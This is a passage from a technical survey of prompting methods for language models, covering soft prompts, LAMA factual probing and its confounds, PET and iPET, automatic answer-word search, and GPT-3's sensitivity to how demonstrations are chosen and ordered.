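They also used the method for classification. RoBERTa-large classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly when the automatic prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" came between the review and the blank, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt and 96.7% for fine-tuning. On two datasets about paraphrase and inference, neither automatic nor handwritten prompts did much better than chance.

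### Soft prompts

A prompt made of tokens can use only token embeddings, and BERT has about 30,000 of these. Training a soft prompt can produce any vectors. The search is also simpler, because gradient descent can adjust a vector a little at a time, whereas a search over tokens can only swap one token for another.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, started from the observation that context can steer a model without changing its weights. If "Barack" comes before a gap, "Obama" becomes much more probable. They hoped that a well-chosen context could steer a model through a whole task in the same way, such as describing a data table in a sentence. They put a short sequence of trained vectors, the prefix, in front of the input. It acts on every layer of the network, not only on the first. (This prefix is not the prefix prompt described earlier, which is made of words.)

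In the notation of Liu and colleagues, θ stands for the frozen weights of the model and φ for the numbers in the prefix, which form a matrix M_φ. Training looks for

max over φ of Σ log P(y_i | h_<i; θ; φ)

where y_i is the i-th token of the correct output and the sum runs over all of its tokens. The term h_<i stands for the network's internal activations at all earlier positions, which include the prefix, the input and the output so far. At the prefix positions the activations are simply the rows of M_φ. At every other position the frozen network computes them from what comes before, so the prefix influences everything after it. Fine-tuning maximises the same kind of sum by changing θ.

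On GPT-2, a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model did roughly as well as fine-tuning at turning tables into sentences. On BART, prefixes did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news. Fine-tuning scored 37.25 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 36.05 for a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model and 35.05 for one with 0.1%. With small training sets, prefix-tuning did better than fine-tuning on average.

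*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the method by putting trained vectors only at the input. This requires training E × P parameters, where E is the embedding length and P is the number of vectors. For the largest version of T5, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output, E is 4,096, so a five-vector prompt has 20,480 parameters. Fine-tuning changes all 11 billion weights, and a full set must be stored for every task.

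They compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, using five sizes of T5. Google had pre-trained T5 to fill in missing stretches of text, which makes it hard to steer with a prompt, so they first gave it some extra pre-training on continuing ordinary text. Prompt tuning did clearly worse than fine-tuning on the small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. The largest model did well even with a single trained vector. A prompt-tuned T5 with less than 1/220 of GPT-3's parameters also beat GPT-3 with demonstrations, which had scored 71.8. This comparison favours prompt tuning, which could use the whole labelled training set, while GPT-3 had at most 32 examples per task.

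Prompt tuning sometimes carried over better to new material. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, while the fine-tuned model scored 54.3. Lester and colleagues suggested that freezing the weights keeps a model from memorising quirks of one dataset.

Soft prompts are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues found that the real words nearest to each trained vector were closely related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the vectors in sequence didn't read as an instruction. Words like "science" and "technology" were common near the prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about 20% of which concern nature or science. The task's labels were often among the nearest words too, which suggests that the prompt had stored the list of permitted answers.

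Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, applied the idea to LAMA with OptiPrompt, which trains a separate set of vectors for each relation. With it, BERT-base reached 48.6% on T-REx, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt in their own run. They then asked whether the extra 6.4 points came from facts in BERT that earlier prompts had missed, or whether the prompts had learned the answers elsewhere.

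### Stored, retrieved or supplied

When BERT completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", a reader could draw any of three conclusions:

- **The model stores the fact.** Pre-training has left information in the weights that connects Dante with Florence.
- **The prompt retrieves the fact.** The wording indicates that the question is about a birthplace, and the stored information then determines the answer.
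- **The prompt supplies the fact.** The answer, or a good guess at it, comes from the wording of the prompt or from the name in it, and the model would do as well on a person it had no information about.

Petroni, Jiang and Shin, each with colleagues, treated their scores as lower bounds on the number of facts a model stores, because a model can store a fact that a particular prompt fails to retrieve. But a prompt can also supply an answer that the model doesn't store. The score may then be too high, so the argument for a lower bound works only if prompts don't supply answers.

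### Guesses from names and common answers

When asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT-base answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, also a French actor, it answered Italian, and for Sylvia Lopez it answered Spanish. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) took such answers as a sign that BERT was often guessing from the form of a name. People with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so such guesses can score well on LAMA.

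To measure the effect, they removed questions in which a name hints at the answer. One filter deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they used BERT to predict what language, country or city each part of the name is typical of. They deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three predictions. On the remaining questions, BERT-base scored 20.2%, down from 29.2% on the full set of T-REx and Google-RE facts, and BERT-large scored 23.0%, down from 30.6%.

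The filter deletes the question about Jean Marais whether or not BERT stores the fact, so the nine-point drop doesn't show how many answers were guesses. The remaining correct answers don't all reflect knowledge either. Zhong and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on the T-REx part of the filtered questions, slightly more than BERT-base with handwritten prompts (21.8%).

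In LAMA, the five most frequent answers for a relation cover 48% of its facts on average. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations but with every answer equally frequent within a relation, so that the top five cover only 8%. BERT-large's five most frequent predictions covered 58% of the questions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, so it was giving much the same answers to very different questions. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

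Cao and colleagues also removed the subject and asked BERT to complete sentences like "[blank] was born in [blank]", so that its predictions for the second blank depended only on the template. For more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated above 0.6 with those BERT made when given the subject. They called the process "guided guessing", in which the template sets the likely answers and the subject adjusts them somewhat.

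This explains much of the improvement from better prompts. Cao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, to measure how far the predictions from the template alone were from the true distribution of answers in LAMA.

| Prompts | Accuracy on LAMA | KL divergence from LAMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 30.4% | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.5% | 10.40 |
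| AutoPrompt | 40.4% | 10.27 |

Templates scored higher when their default answers were closer to the answers in the dataset. For the city where someone worked, "[X] used to work in [Z]" got 11.0% right, and "[X] was born in [Z]" got 40.3%. The second template is about birthplace, but its default answers happen to match the dataset's.

Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT and similar models are not reliable knowledge bases when queried this way. I think their evidence better supports calling the models unreliable than saying they hold no facts. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's 16.5% must reflect some information about the subjects, either in their names or in the model's weights. Part of the drop from 30.4% may also come from harder questions. A dataset in which every answer appears equally often includes more rare answers, and Petroni and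 colleagues had found that BERT did better on answers that its training text mentions often.

Their tests of other kinds of help support the same conclusion. Putting a solved example such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the question made BERT more likely to give the right type of answer, but did not help it choose the correct answer within that type. Adding a relevant passage helped mainly when the passage contained the answer or made it easy to reconstruct.

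### Training a prompt on a network that knows nothing

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both learned from up to 1,000 training facts per relation, which gave them an extra source of information. Researchers had assumed this was harmless as long as none of those facts were in the test, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't reveal where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues showed that the assumption was wrong. Without a language model, they trained a simple classifier that counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. It answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

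They then trained soft prompts on a copy of BERT-base with random weights. This network stores no facts, so any correct answers must come from the facts used to train the prompts. It answered 19.9% of a subset of LAMA questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the pre-trained BERT-base using the same method. Most of the random network's correct answers came from prompts that always produced the most common answer for a relation.

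AutoPrompt got nothing right on the random network, probably because the search is harder there, but on the pre-trained BERT it found prompts that, like the soft prompts, drew the same answer almost every time. Its prompt for musical genre produced "jazz" more than 95% of the time and scored 55.3%, the same as a soft prompt that made the random network answer "jazz". For the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal consecrated" made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues' ban on answer words hadn't prevented this, because other words can point to an answer just as well. When Jiang and colleagues' method added a single word, changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a", the share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, though only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

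To see what remained, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the word-counting classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random embeddings did after fine-tuning on the training facts. All other facts were hard.

| Facts | Handwritten | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
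| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's 11-point advantage over handwritten prompts falls to 2.4 points on the hard facts, so most of it probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt keeps an 8.7-point advantage, which suggests that it also retrieves facts that the other prompts miss. The division into easy and hard facts isn't perfect. Some hard facts may follow patterns that the three control models didn't find, and BERT may well store many of the easy ones, so subtracting the random network's 19.9% from 50.8% doesn't give the share of facts that BERT stores.

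### "Not" and other distractions

Handwritten prompts have no training facts to exploit, but models often give the same answer when a prompt is negated. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's templates. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 after "Birds can" and about 0.74 after "Birds cannot". For T-REx relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as place of birth, its top prediction stayed the same 45% of the time when "not" was added. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%.

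These results show that a high probability for "fly" is not a statement that birds can fly, and may only reflect how often "birds" and "fly" occur together. They leave open whether BERT stores the fact that birds fly. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the training text for BERT to learn from. They trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and it got about 90% right on sentences it had seen but only 20% on new ones. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it got all the new ones right.

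Their other experiment put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, in front of the question. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large's top prediction was "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. On the same group of T-REx relations, a random word lowered accuracy by 22 points, and a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly lowered it by 60. The latter drop was still 41 points when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." separated the wrong answer from the question.

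The misprime doesn't change BERT's weights, so if BERT had stored these facts, the misprimed prompt failed to retrieve them. Alternatively, some of the original answers may have been weak guesses that a single word could overturn. Kassner and Schütze leaned towards the second explanation and described BERT's method as closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall. LAMA can't show which explanation is right, partly because it doesn't let a model abstain.

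### Facts that models hold but do not state

More recent work on larger models has returned to the idea behind the lower bound, that a model may store more than its answers reveal. One approach is to look inside the network. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge by comparing two kinds of function that rank a question's possible answers, some right and some wrong. An external function uses only what the model outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, while an internal function can also use the network's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks the answers more accurately than any external function does. Its experiments strongly indicated that such knowledge exists.

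An internal function of this kind is usually a small classifier that researchers train on labelled answers, so, like a trained prompt, it could learn a pattern from the labels that the model itself doesn't use. Shin and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer prompts to classifiers in 2020, but a year later Zhong and colleagues found that trained prompts have the same problem. The finding about hidden states is also in dispute. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (October 2026) has the subtitle "Mostly Not".

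*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides firmer evidence that the form of a question can keep a model from giving an answer it can otherwise produce. Without demonstrations, models failed several multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open form, so the problem with those questions was retrieval. The researchers attributed these failures to the models' small size and used five demonstrations in their later tests.

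Demonstrations did not remove the effect of wording. Paraphrasing only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13% in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell by 6% to 10%. Part of the original scores must therefore have depended on how the wrong options were worded. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

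## PET: fill-in-the-blank templates combined with training

LAMA's handwritten prompts and GPT-3's demonstrations leave a model's weights unchanged. In early 2020, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich combined prompts with fine-tuning. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* describes their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), which fine-tunes a masked language model to fill the blank in a cloze prompt with the right answer word. PET can work with as few as ten labelled examples.

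Schick and Schütze used three remarks about food to explain why a few examples are often not enough. Suppose "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has label A, and "You can get better sushi for half the price" has label B. The label for "Pizza was average. Not worth the price" is unclear, since A and B could stand for pizza and sushi, or for praise and complaint. Someone who knows the task is to spot remarks about price will choose B. A template can describe the task to a model in this way.

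### The procedure

1. A person writes several templates and an answer mapping for each. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, Schick and Schütze wrote four templates, including "All in all, it was" and a blank, and used the answer words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" with all of them.
2. For each pair of template and mapping, a separate copy of the model is fine-tuned on the labelled examples. Schick and Schütze did this three times per pair, because results vary between runs.
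3. The fine-tuned copies together label a large set of unlabelled texts, 10,000 for each label in the task. Their scores count for more if their template already did well on the labelled examples before any training.
4. An ordinary classifier, with a new output layer like BERT's, trains on these machine-labelled texts.

The finished classifier needs no template. The prompts serve only to produce training data for it.

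PET uses several templates because nobody can tell which one is good without many labelled examples. With ten examples, accuracy on restaurant reviews after fine-tuning ranged from 39.6% with the worst template to 52.4% with the best. PET reached 52.9% without anyone having to choose a template.

To guard against catastrophic forgetting, the model continues to practise predicting masked words in the unlabelled texts during step 2. The quantity that training minimises is

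L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_MLM

where L_CE measures the error on the labelled examples, L_MLM measures the error on masked words, and α is 0.0001. The extra practice helped a great deal with ten examples and mattered less with more.

### One inference example

Take the texts "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie", which contradict each other. One of PET's templates is the inference template from the first section, which gives:

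"Mia likes pie? [Z], Mia hates pie."

"Yes" stands for entailment (the second text follows from the first), "No" for contradiction, and "Maybe" for neutral, which covers everything else. The model gives each word in its vocabulary a raw score for the blank. PET keeps only the scores for these three words and applies softmax to them. The scores in the table are invented.

| | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
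| Score before training | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability before training | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score after training | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability after training | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The error on this example, −log P(No), falls from 1.41 to 0.41. Training lowers it by adjusting weights throughout the model, which also affects the answers to other pairs.

Suppose two fine-tuned copies score an unlabelled pair. The first gives "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" scores of 1, 4 and 2, and the second gives "Right", "Wrong" and "Maybe" scores of 2, 3 and 1. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the combined scores are 1.4 for entailment, 3.6 for contradiction and 1.6 for neutral. Applying softmax directly would give 8.9%, 80.2% and 10.9%, but PET first divides the scores by 2, which gives 19.6%, 58.8% and 21.6%. The final classifier trains on these probabilities, which preserve more of the copies' uncertainty than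 the single label "contradiction" would.

### From ten labelled examples to a thousand

Schick and Schütze compared PET with ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets, using RoBERTa-large for both. Each cell gives the accuracy of fine-tuning, then of PET.

| Labelled examples | Restaurant stars | News topics | Question topics | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 / 52.9 | 25.0 / 87.5 | 10.1 / 63.8 | 34.2 / 41.8 |
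| 50 | 44.8 / 60.0 | 82.1 / 86.3 | 52.5 / 66.2 | 45.6 / 63.9 |
| 100 | 53.0 / 61.9 | 86.0 / 88.3 | 62.9 / 69.2 | 47.9 / 74.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.0 / 64.8 | 86.9 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 72.7 | 73.1 / 85.3 |

With ten examples, fine-tuning did no better than guessing. With a thousand, it matched or nearly matched PET on three datasets but was still 12 points behind on natural language inference.

PET had an advantage in this comparison because ordinary fine-tuning did not use the unlabelled texts. Two checks suggest that these texts explain only a small part of the gap. When Schick and Schütze gave RoBERTa extra pre-training on the unlabelled restaurant reviews, ordinary fine-tuning improved but still did clearly worse than PET. When they stopped PET after step 2 and let the fine-tuned copies vote, accuracy with ten examples fell by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

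An iterative version called iPET makes more use of unlabelled texts. For each copy of the model, a random quarter of the other copies label some texts, favouring those they are most confident about. Each copy then trains again on five times as many examples as before, and the cycle repeats. With 100 labelled examples, this raised accuracy on inference from 74.7% to 78.4%. With none, iPET reached 87.5% on news topics, slightly more than fine-tuning did with 1,000 labelled examples.

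### PET against GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared a few months after PET. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) compared the two on SuperGLUE. PET was given 32 labelled examples per task, the same number as GPT-3, and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. It was used to train ALBERT, a masked language model with 223 million parameters.

| System | Parameters | Labelled examples per task | SuperGLUE average |
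|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 32 | 71.8 |
| ALBERT with PET | 223 million | 32 | 74.0 |
| ALBERT with iPET | 223 million | 32 | 75.4 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 11 billion | full training sets | 89.3 |

PET did better than GPT-3 on five of the eight tasks, with a model 785 times smaller that trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did far worse than PET. On development data, the 350-million-parameter version averaged 56.2, compared with 74.1 for PET.

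PET's lead over the full GPT-3 is too small to mean much. On three of the tasks, Schick and Schütze repeated the training (without the unlabelled texts) on three random sets of 32 examples. PET's average over these tasks was 68.0, 63.2 or 67.6, depending on the set, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. Changing the examples can therefore move PET's score by more than its 2.2-point lead in the table.

Testing both methods on the same model gives a better idea of what training adds. ALBERT can't take in 32 demonstrations, so the comparison used XLNet, another model of that period. On CB, a small inference dataset, XLNet scored 56.3% with demonstrations in the prompt and 88.7% with PET. On RTE, another inference dataset, it scored 49.5% and 60.4%. The comparison couldn't be run on a third task because the demonstrations would have needed more than 10,000 tokens.

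Templates and training also did poorly on their own. Over three tasks, ALBERT averaged 38.5 with templates and no training, 43.0 with training and no templates, and 66.6 with PET. Leaving out the unlabelled texts raised PET's average to 68.0. On these tasks, the unlabelled texts were mainly useful for compressing the many fine-tuned copies into one classifier that takes little compute to run. Only iPET scored higher by using them.

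PET originally required every answer to be a single token, which ruled out three of the SuperGLUE tasks. For longer answers, Schick and Schütze put several blanks in the template. If a model's vocabulary splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", the program computes the probability of each piece in its own blank and fills in the more probable piece. It then recomputes the probability of the other piece with the first one filled in, and multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces.

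### Choosing the answer words automatically

Someone still had to pick the answer words, which required understanding the task and knowing which words the model handles well. With 10,000 candidate words and only three labels, there are about a trillion ways to assign a word to each label, too many to search exhaustively.

Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, split the problem into one search per label. For the label "health", the program looks for a word whose probability in the blank separates health questions from all others. Their first scoring rule, the standard likelihood of the training data, chose words such as "the", "Your" and "reader" for nearly every topic. Almost any single word has a probability close to zero, so the rule barely penalises a word for appearing where it shouldn't and favours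 the most common words.

They replaced the likelihood with a likelihood ratio. Because the probabilities are so small, it comes very close to

score(t, y) = average of log q(t | x) over examples with label y − average of log q(t | x) over all other examples

where q(t | x) is the probability of the word t in the blank for the input x. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.05 for every question, and "health" has 0.01 for health questions and 0.0001 for others. The first rule prefers "the" because 0.05 is larger than 0.01. Under the ratio, "the" scores 0 and "health" scores log 100, or about 4.6.

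But the ratio favours rare words. For science questions it found "PLoS", a journal publisher, and "phylogen", a fragment of a word. The researchers therefore limited the search to words that are frequent in the unlabelled texts and fairly probable in the blank. With five labelled questions per topic, the program then found "scientists", "Physics" and "scientist". On inference it found reasonable words for contradiction, "but" and "yet", though its words for neutral included "she", "he" and "god".

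With 50 labelled examples, the average accuracy over the same four datasets was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.3 |
| PET, ten random words per label | 57.2 |
| PET, words from an earlier search method | 62.8 |
| PET, words from the likelihood ratio | 66.4 |
| PET, handpicked words | 69.1 |

Random answer words hurt performance far more here than "cat" and "dog" did in classifying film reviews, a task with only two labels. Sensible answer words seem to matter more on harder tasks.

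Gao and colleagues' method, LM-BFF ("better few-shot fine-tuning of language models"), uses a search that takes more computation. For each label, the program keeps the words to which the pre-trained model assigns the highest probability in the blank across that label's examples. It combines these words into complete mappings from labels to words and keeps the mappings that classify the most training examples correctly before any fine-tuning. It then fine-tunes the model once with each remaining mapping and chooses the one that performs best on a small development set.

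Compared with handpicked words, the words chosen by automatic search raised accuracy on question types from 84.8% to 87.0% but lowered it on film reviews from 92.7% to 91.5%. For reviews, the search chose "irresistible" for positive and "pathetic" for negative. For inference, one of its best mappings used "Hi" for entailment, "Watch" for neutral and "Worse" for contradiction.

LM-BFF did better when it searched for a template instead of using a handwritten one. It gives T5 an example with the answer word in place, and T5 fills in the text around that word. This produced templates such as "A [Z] one." LM-BFF also adds one demonstration per label to each prompt during training, choosing examples that resemble the input. With 16 labelled examples per class, the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 11 points on average, and by about 30 on one inference dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning was better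 at judging whether sentences are grammatical, perhaps because an ungrammatical sentence is an odd way to begin a prompt.

Later methods made smaller changes to the search. *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting* (2022) gives each label the several words that a model predicts with the highest probability for its examples, and again has to handle common words that appear under more than one label. Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023), in *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, start from a handpicked word and add "and" so that the model supplies related words. They reported better results than existing methods on datasets in five languages.

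### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

PET combines a prompt with unlabelled data and about a dozen models, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the prompt. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned single copies of RoBERTa-large, either with a prompt or with an ordinary new output layer. Their 1,892 training runs used from ten examples to the full training set.

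Each method gives a curve of accuracy against the number of examples. At any accuracy that both curves reach, the horizontal distance between them is the number of extra examples that ordinary fine-tuning needs to match the prompt. The worth of the prompt is the average of this distance over all such accuracies. As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, which give the model no information before training.

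| Task | Worth of the prompt | Worth with first names as answer words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference, large) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (inference, small) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (inference, very small) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (same word, same sense?) | −424 | −70 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the answer words on CB, but almost none did on MNLI, presumably because there was enough data for the model to learn that a particular name means "contradiction". Switching between sensible templates rarely changed the results more than random variation between runs did.

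These figures are rough. Le Scao and Rush reported the best of four runs at each size. When they used the average instead, the prompt's worth fell to 72 on RTE and rose from −424 to 447 on WiC. The large benefit on MNLI and the smaller one on CB appear with both methods.

A prompt was worth no fewer training examples on large datasets, but it improved accuracy less. It was worth 90 examples on CB, which has only 250, and 3,506 on MNLI, which is less than 1% of that dataset's 392,702. Accuracy curves flatten as data grow, so a fixed number of extra examples helps less on a larger dataset. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning caught up with LM-BFF on an inference dataset at about 256 examples per class.

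### Labelled examples that nobody counted

A researcher who tests ten templates on a large labelled set, picks the best and reports its result as using "32 examples" has used far more than 32. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) called this tuned few-shot learning, and distinguished it from true few-shot learning, where only the few examples are available. They pointed out that people with a large labelled set could train on it instead.

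To measure the difference, they gave models of the GPT family, up to the full GPT-3, five demonstrations and about a dozen candidate prompts for each relation in LAMA. They chose a prompt by cross-validation, in which each example takes a turn as the test question while the other four serve as demonstrations. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which the researchers found using held-out examples, as earlier work had done. The chosen prompts were only slightly better than a prompt picked at random, and using up to 40 examples to choose them did not clearly help.

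Fine-tuning with prompts had the same problem. ADAPET, a successor to PET, had averaged 77.3 on SuperGLUE with settings tuned on validation data. When Perez and colleagues chose two of them (how long to train and how many words to mask) using only the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0, below PET's 74.1 on the same data. PET's creators had not tuned their settings on a validation set, but Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone could design such an elaborate method without checking it on labelled data. Gao and colleagues had already limited their development sets to the size of their training sets for this reason.

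### Templates with no words

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, asked whether a trained model needs the template's wording. Their null prompt consists of the input and a blank, which comes after a single text and either between or after a pair of texts. It keeps the answer words, such as "great" and "terrible". They tested it on eight classification datasets, with 16 examples per class for training and another 16 for choosing settings. They also tried training only the bias terms, constants that the network adds at each layer, which make up 0.1% of the parameters. The table gives the unweighted average of the eight scores.

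| Method | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, no training | 54.0 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Handwritten template, all weights trained | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Null prompt, all weights trained | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Handwritten template, bias terms trained | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Null prompt, bias terms trained | 72.5 | 65.4 |

With RoBERTa, the wordless template did nearly as well on average as the handwritten one. With ALBERT it scored four points lower, or nearly nine when only the bias terms were trained. Some tasks had much larger losses than the average. When all of RoBERTa's weights were trained, removing the words lowered accuracy on RTE from 68.8% to 54.6%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and on film reviews from 92.6% to 83.8%.

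The handwritten templates came from earlier work, and Logan and colleagues suspected that they had been tuned on large validation sets. When they wrote new templates by intuition and didn't adjust them, the results were noticeably worse, and null prompts beat them on more datasets. Even a null prompt with random answer words significantly beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the eight datasets with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. That setup doesn't describe the task at all, so some of PET's advantage must come from having the model predict a word at a mask, as it did throughout pre-training.

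### Five ways to combine a prompt with training

By mid-2021, researchers were using the word "prompting" for methods that differ in what they train. Liu and colleagues sorted them into five strategies.

| Strategy | Model's weights | Prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptless fine-tuning | trained | none | BERT |
| Tuning-free prompting | frozen | fixed | GPT-3 |
| Fixed-LM prompt tuning | frozen | trained | prefix-tuning |
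| Fixed-prompt LM tuning | trained | fixed | PET |
| Prompt+LM tuning | trained | trained | P-Tuning |

P-Tuning inserts a soft prompt into a template and can train it along with the model's weights. Its successor, P-Tuning v2, freezes the weights and trains vectors at every layer. According to *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025), P-Tuning v2 may still do worse than full fine-tuning on some tasks that label each word of a text, particularly with smaller models.

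Much of the work called prompting in 2021 was fine-tuning with a better input format. PET and LM-BFF, for example, change the weights for each task, as BERT's users did, so each task still has its own model. Schick and Schütze themselves described PET as "a finetuning method for text classification tasks" in *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training*. Liu and colleagues noted that most prompting research on text classification followed the same strategy. Of the 63 works their survey tags by strategy, 28 train the model's weights in at least some experiments, 8 train only the prompt, and 27 train neither.

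## Why GPT-3's answers changed with examples, order and answer words

OpenAI trained neither GPT-3's weights nor the prompt for a particular task, so the results depended on what the user wrote. In 2021 several research groups measured this effect by keeping the model and test questions fixed while changing the demonstrations, their order, the template or the way of reading off the answer. Accuracy could range from the level of guessing to that of a fine-tuned system.

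### The same examples in another order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) split a few-shot prompt into its format (the template and answer words), its demonstrations and their order. Their main test was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, half positive and half negative. They drew ten random sets of four demonstrations and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

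Swapping the order of two demonstrations can change the model's accuracy. One was a review calling a Disney sequel lame, and the other was a review calling a quiet independent film worth seeking. The model got 88.5% of the test sentences right with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

Accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations, and a single demonstration could be worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues also wrote 14 new formats for the film reviews, including a question and answer, a conversation and an imitation web page. Some did better than others on average, but with every format, accuracy depended heavily on the demonstrations.

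Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for a rule that would identify good orders and found none. They ran all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the full one correlated at 0.05, so knowing which orders worked well on one model did not help predict which would work well on the other. By comparison, fine-tuning a model again from a different random start usually changes its accuracy by less than one point.

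Using a larger model made accuracy more consistent only on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the full model. But on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the full model averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The figures for the full model are the least certain because OpenAI charged for access, and Lu and colleagues could afford to test only two sets of demonstrations in 12 orders each.

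### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to three biases in the model that are unrelated to the input.

**Majority-label bias** is a preference for labels that appear often in the prompt. If three of four demonstrations are positive, the model calls too many reviews positive. One demonstration can be worse than none because the model often repeats that demonstration's label. The bias also affects open questions. On LAMA's factual questions with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

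**Recency bias**, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, is the main reason why order matters. It can outweigh the majority label in the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. On LAMA, the model gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 points more often than it should have, and the fourth demonstration's answer 16.1 points more often.

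**Common-token bias** is a preference for words that are frequent in the pre-training text. On DBPedia, where every topic is equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it. The automatic searches for answer words had to guard against very common words for a similar reason.

All three biases shift the model's probabilities in one direction for every input. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including the negative ones, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. But it gave the truly positive reviews even higher probabilities, and a cut-off of 0.68 would have sorted 94% of the reviews correctly. In this case the model could tell the reviews apart, and the poor score came from the prompt and the cut-off.

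### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

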